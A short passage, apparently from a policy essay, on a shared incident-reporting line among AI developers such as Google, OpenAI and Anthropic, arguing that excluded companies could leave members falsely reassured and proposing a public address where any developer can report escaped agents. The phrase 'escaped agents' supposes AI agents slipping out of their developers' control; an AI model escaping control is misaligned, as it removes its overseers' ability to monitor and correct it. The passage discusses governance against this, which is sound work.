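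A line that leaves out some developers could still mislead its members. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hear nothing for a month, they may assume nothing has gone wrong, when in fact a company outside the line has a problem and no way to tell them. They could reduce this risk by publishing an address where any developer, including a Chinese one, can report escaped agents. American export controls restrict what the companies send to China much more than what they receive from it.
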